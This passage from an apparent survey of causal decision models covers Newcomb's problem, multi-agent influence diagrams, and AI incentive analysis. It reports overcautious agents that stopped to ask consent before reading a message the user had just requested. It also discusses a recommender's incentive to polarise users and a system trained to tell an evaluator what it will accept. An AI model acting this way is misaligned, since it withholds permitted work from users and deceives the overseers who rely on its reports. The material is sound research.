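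The objection to Spohn applies here as well. A single node for the decision rule assumes that the rule the predictor examined is the one the agent uses now. If she can revise it in between, the graph needs two nodes, and revising the later rule does not change the prediction. An agent who can see the million would also have to turn down \$1,000 that is certainly hers, to follow a rule that has already had its effect on the prediction. Defenders reply that only people who would turn down the \$1,000 are likely to see the million.

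### Predictors that could exist

Neal argues that the answer depends on how the prediction comes about, and he disagrees with the many philosophers who have treated the predictor as pure fantasy. A modest predictor could be built with existing technology. It could look for statistical patterns in people and their histories that indicate who takes one box, and it would only have to be accurate enough for the two theories to conflict. With 60 percent accuracy, for example, the expected value conditional on each choice is \$600,000 for one box and \$401,000 for both.

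Neal thinks it is clearly right to take both boxes in such a case. The chooser's age and grades, for example, are already fixed, and the box is closed before she starts working out what to do. To strengthen the intuition, he compares the problem with an "impersonal" version that is closer to everyday decisions, and argues that the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election resemble this version too. An evidential decision theorist could accept Neal's account of the mechanism and still point out that people who take one box leave with more money on average.

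Neal argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the person's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the person deciding can't tell whether she is the simulation. This gives causal decision theorists a reason to take one box, because a simulated choice causally determines what is in the real box.

Suppose there is one simulation of the person choosing, and she gives a probability of one half to being it. Taking one box puts the million in the real person's box if she is the simulation, and loses her \$1,000 if she is the real person. The real person's expected gain from taking one box is $0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000$, or \$499,500. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

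This approach keeps causal decision theory and supports taking one box without interventions on mathematical facts. But it depends on a disputed view of consciousness, and on the simulation caring about the real person's money. Someone who was sure no simulation could have her experiences would conclude that she was the real person and should take both boxes.

### Which arrows survive the choice

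Suppose researchers watch a thousand people face the predictor. They then make another thousand take one box or both according to a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. In the first group, 99 percent of those who take one box find the million. In the second, about half do, whichever boxes they take. MacDermott and colleagues describe the first kind of study as the way to get the probabilities for evidential decision theory, and the second as the way to get those for causal decision theory. In Dawid's terms, the regime indicator is idle in the first study and set in the second.

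A person in front of the boxes cannot learn from either study which rate applies to her. The predictor examined her just as it examined the first group, and nobody is forcing her choice. But she also regards the choice as hers to make, and wants to know what would follow from each option.

In the chapter *Decision Making via Graphical Models* (2014), David Danks attributes the difficulty to two incompatible ways of seeing a choice. The person choosing treats the choice as independent of the causal structure around her, while an observer sees it as an effect of that structure, just as the temperature outside affects who wears a sweater. Danks argues that a graph can represent either view but not both at once. To represent the chooser's view, he gives the action an extra parent, which stands for the decision process and has no causes of its own.

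The modeller has to decide which node the person sets and which arrows remain when she sets it, because the graph doesn't determine this. The probabilities and the best choice then follow by arithmetic. The person should take both boxes if the arrow from her disposition to her act is removed, but only one if she sets something earlier that the predictor also responds to. A milder form of the same issue arises whenever an analyst treats a real decision as an intervention. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start from models that assign a distribution of outcomes directly to each action, and examine which assumptions, especially about symmetry, would justify treating a decision this way.

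### How people treat their own choices

Psychologists have studied which arrows people remove when they make decisions. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. If so, we would expect people not to treat their own act as evidence about its usual causes.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, tested the proposal in four experiments. In two of them, participants could base their choices on either the statistical relation between actions and outcomes or the causal structure behind it, and they relied on the causal structure. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. However, Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss faulty inferences such as self-deception, in which people act as if they could change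 a cause by producing one of its effects.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. Danks cites studies in which people's decisions changed with their beliefs about the causal structure, in ways that the observed associations alone couldn't explain. Participants also chose better when they deliberated than when they answered immediately.

But *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) finds that people's judgments usually move less far than a causal graph implies, though in the right direction, and often violate the causal Markov condition. In one experiment it reviews, participants knew that a cause was present and judged how likely one of its effects was. Learning that a second effect was absent should have made no difference, but it lowered the average judgment from 75.8 to 66.5 percent when both effects had the same mechanism, and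 from 75.1 to 72.0 percent when the mechanisms were different. Participants may have assumed a cause that the experimenters left out, such as something that could block the shared mechanism.

If people treat their choices as interventions, most of them should take both of Newcomb's boxes. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier results, which mostly point the other way:

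| Who answered | Number | Would take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| Participants in a 1979 experiment | 19 | 89% |
| Participants in a 1992 experiment | 40 | 65% |

Among philosophers surveyed more recently, about 31 percent favoured taking one box and 40 percent favoured taking both. The magazine's readers had chosen to write in after reading an argument for each side. In the 1979 experiment, participants may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. A person who believes this can treat her choice as an intervention and still take one box, because her graph has an arrow from Choice to Prediction. The 1992 experiment tried to rule out this belief by using a computer program that made its predictions from an existing database, and a smaller share of participants took one box.

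The new studies in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* support this explanation. A majority took one box in one study, but a majority took both in another that did more to rule out backward causation. That fits Hagmayer and Sloman's theory, but the people who took both boxes don't seem to have reasoned quite like causal decision theorists. They made no distinction between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen, whereas Joyce would take both boxes and hope to learn that he had taken one.

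## Influence diagrams for several agents and for AI systems, 2001–2026

In Newcomb's problem the predictor has nothing to gain, so a chance node is enough to represent it. When both parties have goals, each one's best choice may depend on the other's. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to such cases. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one player, and each player tries to maximise the sum of her own utilities. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only her own.

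### A patio and a neighbour's tree

In Koller and Milch's example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view of the ocean. She considers poisoning it. The numbers in this version are invented, with money in thousands of dollars:

1. Alice decides whether to poison the tree, which costs her 1.
2. The tree falls sick with probability 0.8 if she poisons it and 0.1 if she doesn't.
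3. Bob sees whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it. He can call a tree doctor for 3.
4. Alice sees whether the doctor comes, but can't judge the tree's health herself. She then decides whether to build the patio.
5. Over the winter a sick tree dies with probability 0.3 if the doctor has treated it and 0.9 otherwise. A healthy tree survives. Bob loses 10 if the tree dies. The patio gains Alice 6 if the tree is gone and loses her 2 if it is still there.

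Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if a player can't find the best policy for the second without considering the policy for the first. They test for this with d-separation. To find out whether Doctor is relevant to Patio, one gives Doctor a dummy parent, which stands for Bob's policy. If Patio and its parents d-separate the dummy from the utilities that Alice can still affect, Bob's policy is irrelevant to her. The results for this game are as follows:

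| Decision | Policies that are relevant to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (Bob) | none | Bob already sees whether the tree is sick, and the patio doesn't affect him |
| Patio (Alice) | Doctor | what the doctor's visit reveals about the tree depends on when Bob calls the doctor |
| Poison (Alice) | Doctor, Patio | both affect what she gains from a sick tree |

The decisions can therefore be solved one at a time, in the order of the table. If the tree is sick, Bob expects to lose 9 without the doctor and $3 + 0.3 \times 10 = 6$ with him, so he calls the doctor exactly when the tree is sick. If Alice sees a visit, she knows the tree is sick, and building is worth $0.3 \times 6 - 0.7 \times 2 = 0.4$. Without a visit, she knows the tree is healthy and doesn't build. Poisoning the tree is worth $0.8 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.68$ to her and leaving it alone is worth $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, so she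 leaves it alone. If there were no tree doctors, poisoning the tree and building would be worth 2.76, and she would do both.

Now suppose Bob can't tell whether his tree is sick. Poison and Doctor are then relevant to each other, so neither can be solved first. If Alice is sure to poison the tree, Bob should call the doctor. But if he is sure to call, she shouldn't poison it, and then he shouldn't call. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with Alice poisoning the tree with probability 0.57 and Bob calling the doctor with probability 0.73. The tree's chance of dying rises from 3 to 23 percent.

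In general, one draws a "relevance graph" with an arrow between two decisions whenever one relies on the other, and groups the decisions that form loops. The groups can then be solved in sequence. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes how Koller and Milch's method turns each group into an ordinary game tree and solves it. This can save a lot of computation, but only if the groups are small. If every decision relies on every other, the whole game is one group and the method saves no computation.

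*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that the test, like d-separation, is sound and complete, so a connection it finds may not matter for the numbers in a particular game. The test also determines which arrows run between decision rules in a mechanised graph.

### From advising decision makers to predicting them

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used them in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) to predict what a machine learning system would do if training made it good at its objective. They asked which variables such a system would benefit from observing and which from changing.

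They call the diagram a causal influence diagram because every arrow represents a cause, except the information arcs, which still show what the system knows. Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form was a forerunner, but it requires causal relations only downstream of the decisions, which isn't enough to determine how a system would have acted if something upstream of its decision had been different.

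In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe a program that chooses which posts to show a user and aims for as many clicks as possible. Its diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect the program's model of those opinions, which is available to the program when it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions affect the clicks. The designers want the program to choose posts that suit the user, not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks are easier to get.

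### Three kinds of incentive

Value of information is what the program would gain from observing a variable. Everitt and colleagues add three causal properties and prove a graphical criterion for each in diagrams with a single decision.

| Property of a variable $X$ | Meaning | Path that makes it possible | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response incentive | under every optimal policy, changing $X$ would sometimes change the decision | from $X$ to the decision | original opinions, model of them |
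| Value of control | the agent could do better if it also chose how $X$ comes about | from $X$ to a utility node | original opinions, model of them, later opinions, clicks |
| Instrumental control incentive | the decision's effect on $X$ makes a difference to the agent's utility | from the decision through $X$ to a utility node | later opinions, clicks |

All the paths follow the direction of the arrows. To check for a response incentive or value of control, one must first delete the information arcs from non-requisite parents, since an optimal policy can ignore those parents.

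An instrumental control incentive combines two questions: whether $X$ is worth controlling and whether the agent can affect it. The original opinions are worth controlling, but no post can change them after the fact. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. There is an incentive if, for something the agent might observe and for some $d$,

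$$E[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq E[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

under every optimal policy.

Suppose the program can show a calm post or a polarising one, with these invented click rates:

| User's opinion after seeing the post | Calm post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Extreme | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Extreme users stay extreme. Moderate users stay moderate after a calm post, but half of them become extreme after a polarising one. For a moderate user, the calm post gets 0.50 clicks on average and the polarising post gets $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$, so the program should show the polarising post. If the user saw the polarising post but stayed moderate, as she would have after the calm one, the average would be only 0.30. The other 0.25 comes from changing her opinion, which is the instrumental control incentive.

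### Possible incentives and actual ones

Everitt and colleagues say that a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has that incentive. The recommender's graph admits a response incentive on the original opinions, but the model with these numbers has none, because the polarising post is best for every user.

Now suppose only 30 percent of moderate users become extreme after a polarising post. That post then gets 0.45 clicks from a moderate user, so the program should show calm posts to moderate users and polarising posts to extreme ones, which means it now actually has a response incentive. The program no longer makes anybody more extreme, but by the formal definition it still has an instrumental control incentive on later opinions. A calm post would get only 0.41 clicks if the user's opinion had reacted as it does to a polarising one, so the program gets more clicks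 by keeping her moderate. If clicks didn't depend on opinions, it would have no instrumental control incentive on them.

A path in the graph is therefore a reason for a designer to check the numbers. Even if the numbers create an incentive under an optimal policy, a trained system may not follow such a policy. Its training may never have included a post that changed anyone's mind, or may have stopped before the system could exploit the effect. The criteria also don't show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

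The criteria are more useful for ruling incentives out. If no path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the utility, there can be no instrumental control incentive on those opinions, whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. With the numbers above, the program would then show calm posts to moderate users, whatever share of them it could have converted. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on opinions. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect, because the arrow from posts to opinions remains.

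Another of their examples shows how response incentives relate to fairness. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. The graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the program and race is not. Deleting gender from the data would change nothing, while deleting the high school would remove the incentive but presumably make the predictions less accurate.

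An instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable, not what a system intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. The two ideas nevertheless have the same graphical criteria.

### Causal games and models that fit together

Hammond and colleagues combined the causal and the game-theoretic extensions in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Their models complete a table with Pearl's three kinds of question as its rows:

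| Kind of question | No decisions | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Bayesian network | influence diagram | multi-agent influence diagram |
| Doing | causal Bayesian network | causal influence diagram | causal game |
| Imagining | structural causal model | structural causal influence model | structural causal game |

In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the players learn of it before they choose their policies. Suppose the town stops tree doctors from working, and Bob can still see whether his tree is sick. If Alice doesn't know about the ban, she leaves the tree alone because she fears the doctor, and it dies with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If she knows, she poisons it, and it dies with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The truncated factorisation with the old policies gives only the first probability, and finding the second requires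 solving the game again.

A structural causal game also has a fixed function for each chance variable, so it can answer questions about a particular tree. If Alice poisoned the tree and it fell sick, the probabilities alone put the chance that it would have stayed healthy without the poison between 87.5 and 100 percent, while the functions determine a single figure. As with Dawid's patients, no data could show that the functions are correct.

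Large models are easier to build and solve in parts. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, define models for one agent that can be joined together. Some variables without parents may have neither a probability nor an equation, so another model's output can supply their values. Their first example is a consumer who decides how much to spend now and how much to save. Savings are the only link between the two periods, so one can find the best spending in the later period for every level of savings, then use the value of each level to choose spending in the earlier period.

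Benthall and Lujan repeat such a model over time, with a variable for how much the agent discounts the future, and call the result a structural causal decision process. Standard models of planning with a hidden state assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally on everything it has seen. In the new models, what the agent remembers can be a variable, and remembering can reduce the agent's utility, so forgetting can be part of the best plan. The pig breeder in Lauritzen and Nilsson's example also forgets, but not by choice. Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents to future work.

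### What a robust agent must have learned

Everitt and colleagues predict an agent's behaviour from a causal diagram, whereas *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how to recover the diagram from behaviour. The paper proves that if an agent does well enough under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies determine an approximate causal Bayesian network of that environment. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. If the regret is zero, the network is exact, and for small regret the network's error grows in proportion to the regret.

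The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, but none of the other variables on which the utility depends. A prediction or a bet is like this, but steering a car is not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment.
- The variables include all common causes, and whoever reconstructs the network knows which variables there are and what the utility function is.
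- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention, such as fixing a variable or swapping its "yes" and "no", and under every random mixture of these. It is told which mixture applies.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent can bet that the sneezing visitor is having an allergic attack, winning 1 if she is and losing 1 if she isn't. An observer knows these stakes but nothing about cats and allergies. He can learn about them as follows:

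1. He tells the agent that with probability $q$ somebody will bring in a cat, and that otherwise a pill will prevent any attack. The agent bets only if $q$ is above 0.625. If $p$ is the probability of an attack when somebody brings in a cat, the agent is indifferent when $q(2p - 1) - (1 - q) = 0$, so $p = 1/(2q) = 0.8$.
2. He tells it that with probability $q$ somebody will keep all cats out, and that otherwise an injection will trigger an attack. The agent now stops betting when $q$ passes 0.5. The same reasoning gives $p = 1 - 1/(2q) = 0$. Since bringing in or removing a cat changes the probability of an attack, the arrow runs from Cat to Cat allergy.
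3. He tells it that with probability $q$ nobody will interfere, and that otherwise an injection will trigger an attack. The agent stops betting at about 0.543, so attacks normally have probability 0.08. As 80 percent of visits with a cat lead to an attack and no others do, a cat must be present with probability $0.08/0.8 = 0.1$.

The observer has found the values in the first table of the sneezing network, and the direction of the arrow, without seeing a cat or an attack. An agent whose regret could be as high as 0.04 might switch anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65 in the first step, so the observer could conclude only that $p$ lies between 0.77 and 0.83. With a larger regret, the observer could miss a weak arrow.

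The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. An agent that reacts correctly to every possible intervention has already shown a great deal of causal knowledge, and no real system has to handle them all. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have to learn part of the network. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, since in finely tuned ones a variable can affect the outcome without ever affecting the best choice.

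Still, the result is strong, because a single decision reveals relations among variables that the agent may never observe. It also limits what training can achieve, since passive data usually fit several causal graphs and no method can guarantee robust behaviour from such data alone without assumptions that single out the right graph. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan published this extension in 2025.

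### New goals instead of new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. The probability of moving from one state to another depends on the agent's action and does not change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

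An observer can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. The idea is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that exclude each other. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. If the agent would rather try for more than 30 openings in 100 pulls than for 30 or fewer, the probability is likely above 0.3. Varying the threshold of 30 shows where the agent's preference changes.

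The theorem doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy provides no information about the probabilities. It also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. However, experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem requires better performance than necessary. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

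Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose the state includes two variables that change in the same time step, such as whether there is a cat and whether the visitor has an attack. To plan, an agent needs only the probability of each pair of values given the previous state and its action. It doesn't need to know which variable affects the other, and an observer can't infer this from the agent's choices.

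Savage's theorem requires only that a person's choices be consistent, so the probabilities it derives from them may be wrong. Richens and his colleagues assume that the agent is also successful, which means the probabilities derived from its policy approximately match those of the environment. Saying that the agent "contains a world model" means only that someone could calculate the model from its policy. Richens and his colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses such a model to plan.

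### Can anyone measure a goal?

The theorems take the agent's goal as given. In 2024 MacDermott and three colleagues proposed using causal influence diagrams to measure goals from behaviour. They define a decision as directed at a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it maximises that function. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

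*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so even a random walk is optimal. The measure handles this case by giving a score of zero to any goal the agent can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how one draws the model. They add that the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same turns.

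They also object that a diagram with one agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. Koller and Milch's method covers such cases, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents.

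Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to the view that the measures are useful tools even if they aren't objective. Feeding the mouse first and seeing whether it still runs would remove some of the ambiguity about the cheese. No finite series of experiments would exclude every rival description, but the same is true of most scientific claims. The test on neural networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because it used raw weights. The earlier work that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise looked at a network's activity while it runs, where a goal might be easier to find.

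The objections are also less serious for the incentive criteria, which don't attribute goals to anything. The criteria are used to work out what an optimal policy would do, given an objective that the designers wrote down. The objections become serious again when someone assumes that a trained system has adopted that objective.

### Training a system to say what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to state the problem formally and prove a limit on what feedback can achieve.

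In one example, a system has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and its reward depends on an engineer's verdict. The utility node has arrows from the system's answer and from the engineer's verdict, but none from the actual correctness of the code, which the engineer can only infer. An honest system gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it predicts the engineer will accept.

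If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the system can learn the pattern in those mistakes, the simulator earns more reward than an honest system. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, every system that is optimal for this reward under all changes to the environment is a simulator.

Their main theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with subtle bugs. The honest system and the simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. A training method that selects only for capability may therefore produce either one. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the agent's utility function is known. Both systems could have learned the same correct causal model and differ only in what they use it for.

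The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, for much the same reason that passive data can't distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. It doesn't show that honest systems are impossible, or even unlikely. Nor does it cover methods that select between two equally successful systems on other grounds, such as what researchers find inside them. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

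### Language models that draw the diagram first

Influence diagrams can also be part of an AI system's instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) used language models with tools for operating a phone or running code. Before acting, each model had to draw a causal influence diagram of its task, with nodes for its choices, outside factors, and aims such as helpfulness and safety. A program checked the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The model then received the diagram as a list of nodes and arrows, with an instruction to use it to act more safely and helpfully, and could revise the diagram after each step.

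Hahm and colleagues compared influence diagrams with a basic prompt and with an existing prompt with instructions to put safety first. One of their three tests has 4,050 cases in which running the code would do harm. The four models they tested all date from 2024.

| Model | Refused: basic, safety prompt, diagram | Harm done: basic, safety prompt, diagram |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18%, 31%, 47% | 70%, 54%, 42% |
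| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11%, 26%, 48% | 73%, 46%, 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22%, 42%, 51% | 64%, 43%, 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11%, 22%, 35% | 73%, 60%, 52% |

On 35 risky phone tasks, the diagrams raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by 54 percentage points compared with a safety prompt. The gain was only 13 points on a test that includes openly harmful requests, which a model can recognize as dangerous with little help from a diagram.

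Nobody put probabilities into these diagrams or solved them for the best policy, so they served as structured notes. The comparison with other prompts doesn't by itself show that the causal arrows helped, since drawing a diagram also makes a model write more about consequences before it acts. The extra caution also led GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to complete up to 14 percent fewer harmless phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading a text message the user had just told them to look up.

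## Deterministic relations and the structure of value, 2021–2026

All the diagrams so far start from a chosen list of variables. They work best if no variable is fully determined by others on the list, but many useful variables are. For example, a shop's weekly takings are the sum of its daily takings, and the energies of a gas's particles fix its temperature. A graph of independences represents such relations badly. It also relates causes only to probabilities and leaves utilities to the decision maker's taste, although a decision depends on both. Since 2021, researchers have proposed remedies for these two problems.

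### A copy that no DAG can represent

Suppose a kiosk records the day's temperature in Celsius ($X$) and in Fahrenheit ($Y$), and the number of ice creams it sells ($W$), which depends partly on the temperature and partly on chance. Three things are true:

- Given $X$, $Y$ is irrelevant to $W$.
- Given $Y$, $X$ is irrelevant to $W$.
- $X$ and $W$ are dependent.

Suppose some DAG were faithful to these facts, so that its d-separations matched the independences exactly. Nodes with an arrow between them are never d-separated. Since $Y$ is irrelevant to $W$ given $X$, no arrow can join $Y$ and $W$, and since $X$ is irrelevant to $W$ given $Y$, no arrow can join $X$ and $W$. $W$ then has no arrows, so the graph implies that $W$ is independent of $X$. This is false, so no DAG on these variables is faithful.

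In the hospital where the drug's benefit and the effect of severity cancelled out, a small change in the numbers would have restored faithfulness, but here no change in the distribution of temperatures would restore it. A graph with arrows from $X$ to $Y$ and $W$ is still correct in everything it implies, but it doesn't show that the Fahrenheit reading makes the Celsius reading irrelevant.

The same argument applies to totals. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the mean of several numbers and a later variable that depends on it. Similarly, a shop manager's bonus might depend on the total takings for Monday and Tuesday, plus some luck. Once the total is known, neither day's takings tell us anything more about the bonus, and the total adds nothing if we already know both days' takings. A faithful graph would therefore have to leave the bonus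 unconnected.

Discovery algorithms make this mistake. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain in which the first variable fixes the second. The PC algorithm, a standard version of the three-step method, deletes both lines to the last variable. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), researchers have tried removing the deterministic variables first, or adding tests that detect them. Removal is harmless for the Fahrenheit reading, but it would discard the total, which is the one quantity that the bonus depends on.

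Variables that are nearly copies of each other are also common. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that neighbouring points on a weather map have almost the same temperature. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) questions whether to rely on exact independences in complex systems at all, and looks for other patterns of association that carry information about interventions.

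Extending d-separation to deterministic nodes helps only partly. Even if the graph marks the Fahrenheit temperature $Y$ as a function of the Celsius temperature $X$, the extended rule does not show that knowing $Y$ makes $X$ irrelevant to the sales. The rule uses the fact that Celsius determines Fahrenheit, but not that Fahrenheit can be converted back. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, identifies the general limitation that the rule does not take into account which function determines the node.

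### States as products of independent factors

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of states rather than a list of variables. Any way of sorting the states into groups counts as a variable. A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one state. The factorisation explicitly expresses the state space as a product, whereas a Bayesian network leaves that space implicit.

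Two coins, $A$ and $B$, have four joint states. Let $M$ be whether the coins match. There are four ways to factorise the states: into $A$ and $B$, into $A$ and $M$, into $B$ and $M$, or into a single factor with four values. Each pair works because any two of the variables determine the third. A set of seven states has only the single-factor factorisation, because seven is prime, while a set of eight has 1,681 factorisations.

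A probability distribution factorises if it makes the factors independent:

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the value of factor $i$ in state $s$. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that together fix its value. With $A$ and $B$ as the factors, the history of $A$ is $\{A\}$ and the history of $M$ is $\{A, B\}$.

Histories can change when one learns something. Given an event $C$, a set of factors $J$ generates a variable if it meets two conditions:

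1. Within $C$, the factors in $J$ fix the variable's value.
2. $C$ does not tie the factors in $J$ to the others. Any values of $J$ that occur in $C$ can occur there together with any values of the other factors that occur in $C$.

The history given $C$ is the smallest set that meets both conditions. For the coins, the histories are as follows:

| What is known | History of $A$ | History of $B$ | History of $M$ |
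|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |
| the coins match | $\{A, B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ | empty |
| $A$ is heads | empty | $\{B\}$ | $\{B\}$ |

If the coins match, the only possible states are both heads or both tails. The set $\{A\}$ then fails the second condition, because heads on $A$ can't occur with tails on $B$. A variable whose value is already known has an empty history.

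Two variables are structurally independent given $Z$ if their histories have no factor in common for any value of $Z$. The main theorem, which Garrabrant proved in 2021 and which Garrabrant and colleagues restated with a simpler proof, is that

$$H(X \mid z) \cap H(Y \mid z) = \varnothing \ \text{ for every } z$$

if and only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every distribution that factorises. So $A$ and $B$ are structurally independent, and they become dependent once we know that the coins match, as with any common effect. $A$ and $M$ are not structurally independent. If $B$ lands heads with probability $q$, the coins match with probability $q$ when $A$ is heads and $1-q$ when $A$ is tails, which are equal only if $B$ is fair.

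Structural independence represents all three facts about the kiosk. Let one factor be the temperature and the other the luck in the day's sales. Both thermometer readings have the history {temperature}, and the sales have the history {temperature, luck}, so each reading is relevant to the sales. Once we know either reading, the other has an empty history, so it is irrelevant.

### From a Bayesian network to a factored space

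Garrabrant and colleagues show that any DAG can be turned into a factored space by giving each row of each probability table its own factor. The sneezing network's tables have ten rows in total, so its factored space has ten yes-or-no factors and $2^{10} = 1024$ states, compared with 32 in the original network. One factor is whether the visitor would have an attack if there were a cat, and another is whether she would have one if there weren't. For the network's own variables, structural independence is then equivalent to d-separation.

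Together, the factors for one variable amount to a mapping variable in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, but Garrabrant and colleagues make all the factors independent. In their model, whether the visitor would sneeze with only a cold is independent of whether she would sneeze with a cold and an attack. This assumption does not affect which variables are independent, but counterfactual answers that relied on it would face Dawid's objection that no data can test it.

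### Telling earlier from later

Histories also define an order. $X$ is before $Y$ if $X$'s history is part of $Y$'s, and strictly before it if $Y$'s history contains more. For variables in a Bayesian network, this is the same as being an ancestor.

Garrabrant uses this order to infer a direction from only two observed variables. In an invented example, someone sends a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, and a noisy line flips it with probability 0.1. An observer has a long record of both bits but doesn't know which was sent and which was received. An ordinary Bayesian network can't tell which is which, because an arrow in either direction fits the record equally well.

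The observer can define a third variable, whether the two bits differ. The bits differ with probability 0.1 whatever was sent. If the received bit is 1, they differ with probability $0.07/0.34 \approx 0.21$, and if it is 0, with probability $0.03/0.66 \approx 0.05$. So the difference is independent of the sent bit only. If this independence is structural, the direction follows:

1. The received bit and the difference together fix the sent bit, so every factor in the sent bit's history is in the history of one of them.
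2. The sent bit and the difference have no factor in common. Every factor in the sent bit's history must therefore be in the received bit's history.
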